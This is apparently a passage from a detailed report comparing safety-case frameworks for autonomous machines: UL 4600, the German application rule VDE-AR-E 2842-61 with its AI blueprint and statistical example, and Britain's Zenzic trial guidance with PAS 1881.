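The second edition expanded the independent assessor's task. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that under the first edition, the development team did the substantive technical assessment, while the independent assessor mainly audited completeness and traceability. Koopman (2022) explains in *The UL 4600 Guidebook* that an independent organisation now examines both the form and the technical substance of the safety case.

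The assessor may still be an employee of the developer, but should be independent of the development team. Prince's example was that the director of engineering should not assess the engineering department's work, but a separate group responsible for safety could. An internal assessor can see confidential designs without a contract between companies and is available whenever the software changes.

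An assessor employed by the developer depends on it for a salary and may hesitate to delay a launch. Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm, though the standard leaves the choice to them. UL Solutions calls a trusted, independent third party "a crucial element for safety", but it sells UL 4600 assessments, so it has a financial interest in this advice.

Outsiders learn little from either kind of assessment. When the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". There is no certificate or UL label for the car, and the developer doesn't have to publish the assessment report. The report records how far the developer has met the requirements but does not reveal the contents of the safety case.

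UL 4600 also lets suppliers keep their designs confidential from car makers, through an interface that Lee and Ihm describe. The supplier makes a separate argument for an "element out of context", a component that it assesses without knowing the final vehicle, and gives the car maker only the safety information it needs.

### What the standard leaves out

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated in the press release for the first edition that UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety. The standard does not require lidar or any other particular sensor, and it sets no minimum number of test miles. In the safety case, the developer has to argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests is good enough for the first launch and for each software update.

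The drafters avoided fixed requirements because any such requirement would favour some designs over others at a time when nobody knew which would succeed. Some critics thought it was too early for a standard. Koopman replied in the *Frequently Asked Questions* that UL 4600 could not lock in outdated technology because it required no specific technology. This answers the objection about technology, but a buyer or regulator still cannot use conformance to judge whether one vehicle is safer than another, since two developers can conform with very different error rates.

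UL 4600 also sets no acceptable level of risk. The scope text treats this as a legal and ethical question for society, but in practice whoever writes the safety case has to answer it. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the definitions leave latitude here, because "safe" means acceptable risk and the safety case determines what is acceptable. A developer could in principle set a weak target, argue carefully that the vehicle meets it and satisfy much of the standard. A competent assessor may object, but the standard contains no numerical threshold to support the objection.

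Human supervision is also out of scope. Suppose a car is designed to give a human driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. UL 4600 covers cases where the car gives less warning than that, or where a fault disables the brake pedal, but it does not cover whether ten seconds is enough for a person to take over safely. Similarly, it requires the vehicle to respond properly to a remote operator's commands but does not address whether remote driving is safe overall.

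The exclusion also covers road tests of prototypes, to the extent that the safety argument relies on a person behind the wheel. The Tempe car was such a prototype, and Koopman's slides list the accident under driver-monitored automation. UL 4600, which UL began to discuss a month after the accident, therefore does not address how well a safety driver can supervise a test car.

Other standards and laws cover some of the remaining gaps, such as batteries, seat belts and most of cybersecurity. Koopman and Widen are more concerned about harm that current safety definitions hardly capture. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Some vehicles had stopped because they could not handle the situation, which lowers their own risk of a crash but can delay a fire engine. Eleven of the incidents were in or near the small, poor Tenderloin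 district. A calculation of the city's total risk could look acceptable and still hide a concentration of risk in one neighbourhood.

Lee and Ihm expect the standard to matter in court too. In South Korea, as in many countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered a defect with the knowledge available at the time. Many Korean lawyers consider strict compliance with safety standards sufficient proof of this. That view would be too lenient for UL 4600, since a developer can follow the standard closely and still choose a poor risk target. To judge that target, a court would have to read the safety case, including the parts the developer had kept confidential.

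## VDE-AR-E 2842-61: what the German application rule requires

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case has to cover. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 deals mostly with the engineering work that developers use to build such a case. It applies to autonomous machines in any industry, including warehouse robots, surgical robots and cars. The rule has almost 600 pages in six parts. Its assurance case, called a trustworthiness assurance case, can cover security, usability and other properties as well as safety.

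According to VDE's catalogue entry, *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems*, Part 1 describes a lifecycle modelled on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The "61" at the end of the rule's number refers to IEC 61508.

### What force an application rule has

VDE is the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. In 1970, VDE and DIN, the national standards institute, set up a joint commission called DKE to write electrotechnical standards. DKE's *Organization* (2025) explains that ordinary German standards go through a public enquiry, but that DKE may publish work on safety as a VDE application rule with or without one. VDE invited objections to at least one part of this rule, the draft of Part 5 (VDE, 2022), until 18 January 2023.

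Companies need not follow an application rule unless a law or contract requires it. Under section 49 of the German Energy Industry Act, electricity network operators who follow VDE's rules are presumed to have followed recognised engineering practice (VDE, 2018). A maker of driverless forklifts cannot rely on this presumption, because it comes from energy law. The rule could still matter in a dispute, because judges can use standards as recognised expertise, according to DKE's *Short and sweet*.

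### Where the rule came from and which systems it covers

Much of the rule's structure comes from *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a proposal published in February 2020 by Henrik Putzer, who co-chaired the DKE working group, and Ernest Wozniak of fortiss, a Bavarian research institute. *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a revised version from October 2020, ends with the statement that it "inspired" the VDE rule. The proposal explains the reasoning behind the rule, but it has no normative force, and parts of it may not appear in the published rule.

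The working group invented the term "autonomous/cognitive system". The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the definition from Part 1: "a technical system that is able to generate autonomous and cognitive behavior". This definition repeats the term's two adjectives without explaining them. According to the institute, "autonomous" means without human control, and "cognitive" refers to behaviour that fits the situation.

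Such a system does not have to contain AI. A robot that plans its route with conventional software can qualify. According to the Johner Institute, software that looks for cancer in a CT image does not qualify, even though it uses AI.

The definition is less clear about how much human control it allows. Putzer and Wozniak count driver assistance systems as autonomous/cognitive systems, although a person is still driving. They also want developers to define early which tasks belong to the machine and which to its user. UL 4600 excludes the question of how well a person can supervise a machine, so developers of partly automated machines may find the German rule more helpful.

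### The six parts and the missing guide

The catalogues of VDE and DIN list these editions:

| Part | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms and concepts | July 2021 |
| 2 | Management | June 2021 |
| 3 | Development at solution level | July 2025 |
| 4 | Development at system level | July 2025 |
| 5 | Development at technology level | July 2025 |
| 6 | After release of the solution | June 2021 |

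The rule took longer to complete than planned. In *Artificial intelligence for sure AI quality is now verifiable*, fortiss expected the last two volumes in the first quarter of 2021. Part 5 was still a draft in December 2022, and VDE announced the completed rule only in September 2023, in *Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The new editions of Parts 3, 4 and 5 followed in July 2025. VDE's catalogue does not list what changed or name the texts they replaced, so owners of the older texts have to compare the versions themselves. The entry for Part 3, VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), repeats the description of Part 2, which covers management.

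The working group also planned a seventh part, an application guide. The Johner Institute listed it as postponed around early 2021. The guide was not among the six parts VDE named when it declared the rule complete in 2023.

### How a project decides what "trustworthy" means

The rule uses "trustworthiness" as a collective term for several properties, which it calls aspects. The definition in Part 1, which the Johner Institute quotes, lists three kinds of safety along with security, usability, and compliance with law and ethics. It also lists reliability, availability, maintainability, and whether the machine does its intended job. Developers may add others. For each project, they select the aspects that suit the product and keep that set throughout.

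Part 3 assigns this choice to the person responsible for the solution level, the stage when the team examines the machine together with its users and surroundings. This person must consider user and regulatory requirements and identify the standards that apply, such as IEC 61508 for functional safety.

Suppose a company is building driverless forklifts for a warehouse where people also walk. It selects safety, security, availability and usability. One advantage of keeping this set fixed is that the company cannot drop security from the assurance case if the forklifts later turn out to be easy to hack. But the company has to choose well at the start, when it knows least about the product.

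The selected aspects can conflict. Putzer and Wozniak write that safety and security may support or exclude each other, and that security and usability traditionally conflict. They ask for balanced decisions but offer no formula for making them.

In the warehouse, the security engineers might want each forklift to reject every command from anyone who has not logged in, while the safety engineers want anybody nearby to be able to stop it. The company could fit a stop button that works without a login and require a login to restart. An intruder could then stop the forklifts one by one, which reduces availability, but could not set them in motion. The assurance case should record this decision and the reason for it, because an assessor who looked only at the security claims might see the unprotected button as a mistake.

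### From the solution to the individual component

Putzer and Wozniak describe a reference lifecycle with three levels of development, followed by testing, release and monitoring. The lifecycle sets out how the activities depend on one another, and a team may repeat them. VDE's catalogue entry for Part 4 lists largely the same stages.

The **solution level** covers the whole setting in which the machine works, including its users and everything else it interacts with. Putzer and Wozniak put hazard analysis at this level because most hazards come from placing a machine in an environment. A forklift that endangers nobody in an empty hall can kill someone at a blind corner.

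The team describes the machine twice. The "black box" description covers only what an observer could see, namely the inputs, the resulting behaviour and the division of tasks. For example, the forklift moves pallets and stops for people, while the workers keep the aisles clear. In the "white box" description, the team splits the behaviour into perception, deliberation and execution, then into skills such as detecting an object or recognising where a person intends to go.

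This stage supplies the top of the assurance case: the main claims, the intended use, the assumptions about people and surroundings, and the criteria for accepting the machine's behaviour. The Johner Institute gives the example of a surgical robot, whose maker has to specify whether it may operate on a knee that already contains implants and which tasks the surgeon keeps. Otherwise, nobody can judge later whether the test patients were suitable.

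Collaborative robots are harder to specify because customers can reprogram them for new jobs. For such products, the rule has the concept of "trustworthiness out of context", adapted from the car standard ISO 26262. As with UL 4600's "element out of context", the maker bases the argument on a generic product and stated assumptions. The Johner Institute says makers must still define an intended purpose for the individual uses.

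At the system level, engineers design the machine's architecture and assign requirements to its parts. They may repeat this step several times, for the fleet, for one forklift and for its braking system. Putzer and Wozniak stress traceability, so that a requirement on the brake controller leads back to the claim that the forklift stops for people. These links form the middle of the argument. If a supplier changes the brake controller, the company can follow the links to see which claims it has to check again.

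At the **technology level**, developers build the components. Putzer and Wozniak refer to existing standards such as ISO 26262 for hardware and software, and propose a separate process for AI, called the AI blueprint. The records and test results from this level are the evidence at the bottom of the assurance case.

### Testing, release and the finished case

The team plans its tests during design. It first checks the system against its technical design through inspections, walkthroughs and simulation, and then checks the whole solution.

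The forklift could pass the first check and fail the second if it reliably stops for anyone more than two metres away, as specified, but workers in the real warehouse step out from behind racks one metre away. It would then meet its specification, but the solution would be unsafe. The Johner Institute includes this kind of error, in which a team bases a claim on test results that do not fit the actual place of use, among the problems the rule addresses.

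According to Putzer and Wozniak, the developer compiles the assurance case in the "acceptance and release" phase, just before production, to show how the project reached its trustworthiness objectives. But they also list compiling the case among the tasks at system level, so the team should be collecting the argument well before release. If the team starts writing only a month before launch, it may find that nobody justified an important assumption, at a time when changing the design is expensive.

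According to the Johner Institute, the rule requires a structured argument, for example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with test reports and analyses as evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems with a body, recommends more specifically that the top claim of an assurance case identify the versions of the system and its models, the tasks, the tools and the operating conditions. The developer should also state which changes or observations would require new restrictions or a new validation. A retrained person detector would then be outside the approved case until someone has checked it.

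Part 6 covers the time after release. The manufacturer monitors the product in use, takes corrective action when a problem occurs, and takes preventive action to stop others from occurring, a practice well known from medical devices. In the 2020 proposal, the team returns to whichever stage the problem came from. If forklifts start failing to detect people in new reflective vests, the cause may be the training data or the original assumption about clothing.

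VDE's catalogue entry for Part 6 (2021) mentions monitoring and corrective action but nothing like UL 4600's safety performance indicators. A manufacturer can use those indicators for this purpose.

### Why AI gets its own process

Putzer and Wozniak propose treating AI as a third technology beside hardware and software, as do Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan (2021) in *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks*, although engineers often treat a neural network as a special kind of software. Their main reason is that a network gets its behaviour from examples, so its requirements are only implicit in the data. A reviewer can trace each unit of conventional software to the stated requirement it was written to meet, but no particular weight in a network corresponds to a requirement such as "detect crouching workers".

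Putzer and Wozniak themselves cite evidence against a complete separation: a 2018 analysis by Salay and colleagues of 34 methods for developing software units in ISO 26262. Most of the methods could also apply to machine learning, and seven needed adaptation. A company can therefore keep many of its software practices, but it still needs to replace the broken link between requirement and implementation.

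The Johner Institute describes how the rule restores part of this link. AI components can learn how to do something, the institute writes, "but not the 'what'". Developers define the terms of the use case precisely in an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things that matter in the machine's surroundings, and later use the same terms to measure how well the data cover those surroundings. The company cannot trace "detect crouching workers" to a weight in the network, but it can count the pictures of crouching workers in the training data and report how many crouching workers the network missed in testing.

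An AI blueprint is a template process for one kind of AI method. It has defined inputs and outputs, a sequence of phases, and rules for qualifying the result. Each method needs its own blueprint because methods can differ greatly. A network trained on labelled images, for example, has little in common with a planner that works through logical rules.

In the 2020 proposal, two measures connect the blueprint to the rest of the project:

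- The trustworthiness performance level (TPL) goes in with the requirements. It is a single grade for how well the component has to perform. Safety engineers use integrity levels, security engineers use assurance levels, and data scientists speak of uncertainty. The TPL spares the people who build the component from handling all of these separately.
- The uncertainty confidence indicator (UCI) comes out with the finished component. It indicates how much trustworthiness the developers achieved with the methods and measures they used.

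Putzer and Wozniak give no scale for the TPL and no formula for the UCI, and they left the definition of the confidence measure to later papers. The TPL is also a single grade that doesn't show the reason behind it. Two components could have the same TPL, one because a failure might injure someone and the other because an attacker might steal data. Developers would have to follow the links back to the original analysis to see the difference.

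### A worked example: one network through the blueprint

Putzer and Wozniak illustrate the idea with a blueprint for neural networks that learn from labelled examples. The forklift company could use this blueprint for a network that detects people in camera images.

1. **Initiation.** The team receives the requirements and the TPL from the system level. The company has translated the TPL into a number: the network may miss at most one person in 1,000.
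2. **Design and data preparation.** The team chooses the network's structure and collects labelled pictures. It divides them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Pictures of the same worker on the same day should all go into one set, because otherwise the network would be tested on scenes it practically knows.
3. **Training.** The network learns from the training set. The team uses the validation set to decide when to stop and to compare settings such as the number of layers.
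4. **Verification and validation.** The team checks the trained network with the test set, which it has kept out of training.
5. **Deployment.** The team hands the network back to the system engineers, together with a trustworthiness argument and the UCI.

Suppose the test set has 10,000 pictures, each with one person, and the network misses four people. The measured rate is 0.4 per 1,000, which is below the limit. To check whether this could be luck, the team calculates how often a network exactly at the limit would do this well. Such a network would miss ten people on average and, by the Poisson distribution, would miss four or fewer with a probability of about 2.9%. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. If the network had missed five people, the team could not make this claim, even though the measured rate would be half the limit, because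 the probability of five or fewer misses is 6.7%.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. If the 10,000 pictures show only 200 different people, the evidence is much weaker than 10,000 independent pictures would provide. The team also has to avoid reusing the test set. If the network fails and the team retrains it until it passes on the same pictures, it has in effect been trained on them.

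The system engineers then compare the UCI with the TPL. The company could report the 95% limit as its UCI, but if another company reported a grade based on its methods, nobody could compare the two. Putzer and Wozniak write that following a blueprint yields a component with a "guarantee" to meet its requirements. That word is too strong for a network tested on samples. The team in this example has good statistical evidence about people who resemble those in the test set.

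### What the published rule is known to contain

The descriptions of the published rule that VDE and the Johner Institute have made public include several of the ideas from 2020 but not others.

| Idea in the 2020 proposal | Public descriptions of the rule |
|---|---|
| Solution level above the system level | Subject of Part 3 |
| Aspects chosen for each project | In the definition of trustworthiness in Part 1 |
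| Trustworthiness assurance case | Described by the Johner Institute, with GSN as one option |
| AI blueprints | Named in VDE's catalogue entries for Parts 4, 5 and 6 |
| Trustworthiness performance level | Not mentioned |
| Uncertainty confidence indicator | Not mentioned, though the Johner Institute says the rule deals with uncertainty |

A company should therefore check Parts 4 and 5 before it puts a TPL or UCI into a contract.

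### Criticism and use in practice

The Johner Institute recommends the rule to anyone who develops AI systems but finds the text somewhat academic. Part 3, for example, requires the responsible person to "define trustworthiness measures to cover all trustworthiness goals and further constraints". An engineer who reads this still doesn't know what concrete steps to take. The annexes contain examples, but the institute regrets that the working group shelved the application guide.

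The structure is repetitive too. Each section has objectives, each objective has tasks, and each task consists of activities. In the section on the trustworthiness concept, the instruction to define the relevant aspects appears at all three levels in almost the same words. The institute also found that the rule did not yet define "risk" and "hazard", two basic terms in safety work. These complaints date from about 2021, and the July 2025 editions may have addressed some of them.

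The institute thinks the rule is useful for medical devices mainly because of the argument a manufacturer can present to authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check products under EU law. The rule covers the product's whole life and includes topics missing from existing medical standards, such as uncertainty. The institute thinks it combines well with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The recommendation is not independent, because Putzer and Rasmus Adler, who has long promoted assurance cases, both contributed to the institute's article.

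Public accounts contain more recommendations than results from using the rule. In 2022, Adler and Klaes wrote that industry's acceptance of the rule was unclear, and they knew of only a few smart manufacturing projects that could build experience with autonomous machinery. When VDE announced the completed version in 2023, it named no company or product that had used the rule. Ralph Welge, the working group's other co-chair, instead asked industry to test the rule so that the group could improve it, and said that research still had to fill gaps in verification methods.

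VDE calls the rule the first comprehensive framework of its kind worldwide. UL 4600 had already covered the whole life of autonomous products in 2020, though its main example was self-driving vehicles. The German rule covers a broader range of properties and gives more attention to how people and machines share tasks.

### Assurance cases under EU machinery and AI law

A manufacturer that sells autonomous machinery in Europe has to comply with EU law whether or not it follows the VDE rule. As of late 2026, the relevant law is still the Machinery Directive of 2006. A fleet of forklifts can count as one machine because the directive also covers "assemblies of machinery".

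The directive requires that a software fault in the control system not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers usually demonstrate this by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has recognised for a particular law. Authorities presume that a product that follows these standards meets the legal requirements they cover. The harmonised standards for machinery were written for programmed software. Adler and Klaes concluded that manufacturers could hardly show compliance for a safety function that uses AI, so some machines might stay off the market even if they would make work safer.

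VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is not a harmonised standard, and the Johner Institute reported that nobody planned to make it one. The institute also thought an auditor was unlikely to demand it. A manufacturer can use a trustworthiness assurance case to organise its evidence, but the case does not trigger the presumption of conformity.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. Adler and Klaes examined the 2021 draft, which required manufacturers to include in their risk assessment the risks that appear after sale because of a machine's "evolving and autonomous behavior". The adopted text has a similar requirement. Adler and Klaes see assurance cases with safety performance indicators as a strong way to meet it, but the regulation lets manufacturers choose another.

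The AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require an assurance case either. Providers of high-risk AI systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor their products after sale. Adler and Klaes criticized the draft for attaching measures to each risk class of AI systems while assuming, without saying so, that those measures work and are worth their cost. The tables of safety integrity levels have the same weakness.

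They suggested that lawmakers could write the first steps of the argument themselves and make the resulting high-level claims legal requirements. For a mobile robot, one such claim might be that it detects people in its path reliably enough for its speed and weight. The manufacturer would then argue for this claim with whatever evidence suited its design. They thought that only requiring companies to write an assurance case would probably be too vague, because the law would also have to specify how to develop and audit it.

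International standards bodies have moved more cautiously. ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024, and Germany adopted it in July 2025. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the report is meant to make developers aware of the properties, risk factors, available methods and limits of AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. Adler and Klaes thought the draft was moving towards fixed rules and away from case-by-case arguments. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a follow-up technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

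ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024, gives car makers more direct guidance. It covers AI in road vehicles, including the evidence needed to support an assurance argument, but does not cover warehouse robots or surgical machines.

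## The Zenzic framework: safety cases for vehicle trials in Britain

The Zenzic framework is British guidance on writing and reviewing safety cases for trials of self-driving vehicles. The developer of a trial vehicle usually cannot yet show that it drives safely by itself, so the safety case depends mostly on the person supervising the vehicle, the choice of route and the working procedures. UL 4600 excludes the question of how well a person can supervise a prototype, but this is often the main question in the safety case for a British trial.

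Zenzic is a partnership between government and industry that promotes connected and automated mobility (CAM) in the United Kingdom. It coordinates CAM Testbed UK, a group of test sites ranging from closed proving grounds, such as Millbrook and HORIBA MIRA, to the Smart Mobility Living Lab, which uses public streets in London.

### Why developers had to start again at each site

A self-driving vehicle tested on British roads must be roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator, inside or outside it, must be ready to take control. Companies do not need a general government permit to run these trials. In 2019, the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) published a code of practice that calls on companies to write a detailed safety case before a public trial and to publish a shortened version.

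The code is not law. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) says that the code "requires" a safety case, but PAS 1881, a specification from the British Standards Institution (BSI), uses the word "recommends", which is closer to the code's legal status.

A company also has to satisfy whoever runs the test site, and each site used to have its own requirements. Traffic Technology Today's *UK’s CAM hub Zenzic announces new guidance for self-driving vehicle trials* reports that developers had to write a new safety case from scratch when they moved to another site. Mark Cracknell, Zenzic's head of technology, said they also had to do this when they moved from a private track to public roads. Some of this work was necessary because a new site has new hazards, but a small company gained nothing by rewriting its description of unchanged parts, such as the brakes, under different headings.

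### Three editions in three years

| Edition | Authors | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| First report, 2019 | The transport research company TRL | High-level safety requirements for all the sites |
| Version 2.0, March 2020 | TRL | Seventeen standard headings, three levels of safety case and a process for moving between sites |
| Guidance Edition, 2021 | TRL, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, and WMG at the University of Warwick | Explanations, examples and templates, in one volume for creators of safety cases and another for reviewers |

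Two of the three organisations behind the Guidance Edition also have a stake in the test sites. HORIBA MIRA runs a proving ground, and TRL staff developed the Smart Mobility Living Lab's process for accepting customers. Both organisations know what reviewers need, but they also benefit if developers find the sites easy to use.

In version 2.0, TRL tried to make the sites' demands predictable. Under Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework Report 2.0* (2020), the site and the company rate their confidence in the vehicle, in the safety operator and in their control over the surroundings. A matrix then converts the three ratings into a level:

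- Level 1 covers proving grounds and manually driven vehicles.
- Level 2 is the minimum for trials in public places.
- Level 3 adds evidence or controls for riskier trials, and covers every trial with passengers.

In one of the report's examples, confidence is high in the surroundings, medium in the vehicle and low in the safety operator. The matrix puts this trial at level 2. The level only sets how much evidence the company has to provide, but level 2 still seems lenient for a public trial in which nobody has shown that the operator can take over reliably. Under another part of version 2.0, the company should also show that the operator can always regain control, which it would have trouble doing for this trial.

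The Guidance Edition has no such matrix. It keeps the three factors but advises against scoring a trial's complexity numerically, and leaves the judgement to professionals in each case. It marks some guidance as enough for "preliminary" trials, which take place in a highly controlled environment with a safety driver. Extra guidance applies to "advanced" trials, which have no conventional safety driver. Professional judgement suits unusual vehicles better than a matrix does, but two sites can now follow the guidance and still require different amounts of evidence for the same trial.

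Participants in the three workshops that informed the Guidance Edition wanted central support for people writing safety cases. No such service existed when the Guidance Edition came out, so it told developers to contact each site early. Zenzic held further workshops in November 2021 on how to embed the framework. The resulting report, *Embedding Safety Case: Next Steps for Trialling*, made five recommendations for future work by CAM Testbed UK and government departments to make safety cases more robust and spread good practice.

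### What the safety case contains

The Guidance Edition divides a safety case into three parts:

- **The operational safety case** covers the route, the safety driver, passengers and other road users. It applies to one place and time, so each trial needs its own.
- **The system safety case** covers faults and design limits in the vehicle and its automated driving system. A company can reuse it for trials in the same operational design domain.
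- **The security case** covers physical and electronic interference, from vandalism to hacking.

A safety argument connects the parts. Zenzic's sample diagram uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top goal is that the trial is acceptably safe, and each of the three parts is a module below it. The operational module has further goals, such as a suitable route and a driver who can reduce the risks. The evidence at the bottom includes a route assessment, a risk assessment, training records and a method statement, which sets out who does what and how they do it safely. Companies may write the argument as ordinary text instead.

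Zenzic's *What is a safety case?* describes two ways to support a claim. A company can provide evidence that the vehicle reacts properly to anything it could reasonably meet on the route, or it can compensate for missing evidence, usually with a safety driver. Most research projects lack the time and money for the necessary testing, so they rely on the driver.

The driver has to be able to override the system. Even a simple trial needs tests of the emergency cut-out button, and the security case has to consider whether a hacker could disable the button. If the button works and the driver reacts in time, it matters less whether a steering error came from a software fault, a design limit or an attack.

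The operational risk assessment lists each hazard with its causes, the people affected, the protective measures, the likelihood and the severity. Zenzic expects companies to estimate likelihood by expert judgement, because they will not have enough data to calculate it. The goal is to make every risk as low as reasonably practicable.

Zenzic's sample entry for a collision with a pedestrian rates the likelihood as "unlikely", the severity as "high" and the overall risk as "high". The measures listed beside it include a trained driver, a vehicle that is easy to see and hear, and a "fully tested" automated driving system. The template has room for only one overall rating, so a reader can't tell whether the risk is high before or after these measures. Few trials could honestly list the last measure, since Zenzic also explains that early prototypes have not completed such testing. A company that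 copies the template should add a second overall rating and replace "fully tested" with the tests it has done.

### From first contact to a changed trial

The Guidance Edition suggests the following sequence, which sites may adapt:

1. The company tells the site what it wants to test. The site explains its entry requirements and shares local knowledge, such as school hours, roadworks and places where accidents often happen.
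2. The company writes an operational safety case for that site.
3. Everyone who needs to review the case does so. Besides the site, this can include insurers, highway authorities and landowners.
4. The reviewers list missing information and concerns, and the company revises the case until they accept it.
5. The trial begins, and the company monitors it and records incidents.

The word "accept" is deliberate. A reviewer checks that the company has taken proper care but does not certify the trial as safe, and the company remains responsible. Many reviewers are not experts in the technology. TRL had already explained in version 2.0 that approval would need a more rigorous process, which the sites might lack the skills to carry out. It also feared that companies would test outside the group if the process became too complex.

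Each site also decides for itself whether to accept a safety case. TRL wrote that a site may have its own legal duties and should not have to rely on another organisation's review. A company can therefore take its safety case from Millbrook to London, but the London site has to accept it separately. The company can also bring the record of earlier decisions and recommendations that it should keep under version 2.0, and this may shorten the next review.

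After the safety case is accepted, anyone involved in the trial may propose a change. If the change does not affect safety, the company records it and carries on. Otherwise, the company assesses the effects, plans how to introduce and monitor the change, and asks the reviewer for approval. If the reviewer refuses, the process stops. The weak point is the company's initial decision, because the reviewer never sees a software update that the company wrongly judges to have no effect on safety.

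Incidents can also lead to changes. In Zenzic's sample scheme, a single fault code is left until the next periodic review, and a repeated one pauses the trial. Any collision stops the trial, as does a near miss that could have hurt someone.

### A worked example: from a private track to a public road

Zenzic gives three increasingly complex examples. The simplest is an early self-driving system, fitted to an ordinary production car, that drives slowly on a proving ground. The next is a developed system that carries passengers through a busy town. The last replaces the safety driver with a remote operator. All three could be stages of one project.

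On the proving ground, the company usually needs only a risk assessment, a method statement, an emergency plan and an incident procedure, and the site may provide the last two. For the town, it keeps the safety driver but has to add a good deal more.

| Part of the case | What carries over | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and override | Tests of the cut-out button and general driving training | Training for the route, and evidence that the driver can correct errors in the space available |
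| Operational design domain | Known limits of the system | The junctions, weather and road users in the town |
| Risk assessment | The format, and hazards from the vehicle itself | Hazards involving pedestrians, cyclists, buses, emergency vehicles and passengers |
| Route | Only the method of assessment | Road widths, speed limits, traffic and collision records |
| Security | Analysis of the vehicle's electronics | Threats from people who can now get near the vehicle |
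| Consultation | Contacts with the insurer | Talks with emergency services, the highway authority and residents, and a public version of the case |

Well-planned track tests can provide evidence about safety on the road. Engineers can cause a steering fault on purpose and measure how far the car moves sideways before the driver corrects it. Suppose the largest movement in these tests is 0.7 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.65-metre lane has almost 0.9 metres free on each side, so the driver can correct the fault in time. Where the lane narrows to 2.75 metres, the car has a little over 0.4 metres on each side and could enter the path of oncoming traffic before the driver corrects the fault.

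The company cannot rely on the driver as a safeguard on that stretch, even though the same driver and car passed every test. Zenzic discusses a case like this and suggests leaving the stretch out of the route, having the driver steer manually there, or keeping oncoming vehicles away. The 0.7-metre measurement is also valid only at the speed the engineers tested. Drivers on a track may expect a fault and react faster than they would after two quiet hours in traffic. The company therefore also has to plan breaks and monitor the driver's attention.

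In the last stage, the remote operator can trigger an emergency stop but can steer only at low speed, with a joystick. Evidence about the driver's corrections no longer helps, so the company has to show that the system can drive safely without anyone correcting it. This takes about as much testing as a commercial launch. The tests should cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges. If the company picks its tests from a database of scenarios, it also has to consider what the database lacks, because those tests can't reveal flaws in situations the database omits.

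The emergency stop now depends on a radio link. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13.4 metres a second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds adds four metres to the stopping distance. The company has to measure this delay along the route and show what the vehicle does if the link fails.

### How PAS 1881 differs from the guidance

The Zenzic guidance explains how a company might meet the requirements in PAS 1881. BSI published the first edition of PAS 1881 in February 2020, with funding from CCAV. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a fast-track document that does not have the status of a full British Standard. Following PAS 1881 is voluntary, though a site can make it a condition of entry.

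TRL's 2019 framework formed the basis of PAS 1881, whose technical author was Camilla Fowler of TRL. TRL then used PAS 1881 to update the framework. Nick Fleming of BSI told Zenzic that companies could use the two documents separately or together.

The wording of the requirements is much firmer than Zenzic's. Fowler (2020), in *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing*, set out what a safety case "shall" contain under sixteen headings. For example:

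- The case has to include evidence that a safety driver has enough time to diagnose a problem and respond.
- A remotely monitored vehicle has to be at least as safe as the same vehicle with an alert, competent driver at the wheel.
- If the vehicle uses machine learning, the training data have to represent the conditions in which it will drive.
- An ethics committee has to approve public trials before any testing that could affect participants or bystanders.
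- The case has to name a person who is responsible for making sure the trial complies with it.

The requirement for remote vehicles gives reviewers a clear benchmark, although it does not say how to measure "at least as safe". Other requirements concern only what the document contains. For example, a company meets the insurance requirement by including the insurance details and certificate. Fowler states that a site can reject a company's safety case even if the company complies with the whole specification.

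BSI published a new edition in 2022 under the title *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles*. The Guidance Edition refers to the 2020 text, so a company that uses it with the 2022 edition has to check whether Zenzic's explanations still match the requirements.

### The framework in a remote-driving trial

ENCODE, a six-month publicly funded project, tested the framework on a difficult trial. The Oxford company StreetDrone ran two vehicles at the same time, one in Oxford and one at the Smart Mobility Living Lab in London. Control of each vehicle could pass between a driver on board, the automated system and a remote operator, who could switch between the two vehicles.

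TRL reviewed the safety case twice, using the Guidance Edition and the headings of PAS 1881 as a checklist. In Zenzic's *ENCODE Safety Case*, TRL says its quick first review found places where StreetDrone should add technical information. After StreetDrone revised the case, TRL examined it in more depth, including the limits of the operational design domain and the crisis plan, and made further recommendations.

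StreetDrone scaled up a safety case from earlier trials instead of writing a new one, which is the kind of reuse Zenzic wanted. It told Zenzic that the guidance had helped it do this and had saved time, but gave no figure for the time saved. It already had its own documents, so it checked them against the templates instead of using the templates directly.

The review was less independent than the Guidance Edition recommends. Zenzic advises that, where practicable, reviewers come from outside the organisations that manage a trial or write its safety case. TRL was a partner in ENCODE and had led the writing of a safety case for an earlier StreetDrone trial on the same section of road in London. If StreetDrone built on that case, TRL was partly reviewing its own work, against guidance it had helped to write. An outside reviewer might have questioned assumptions that both companies took for granted.

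### No rule for when a case is good enough

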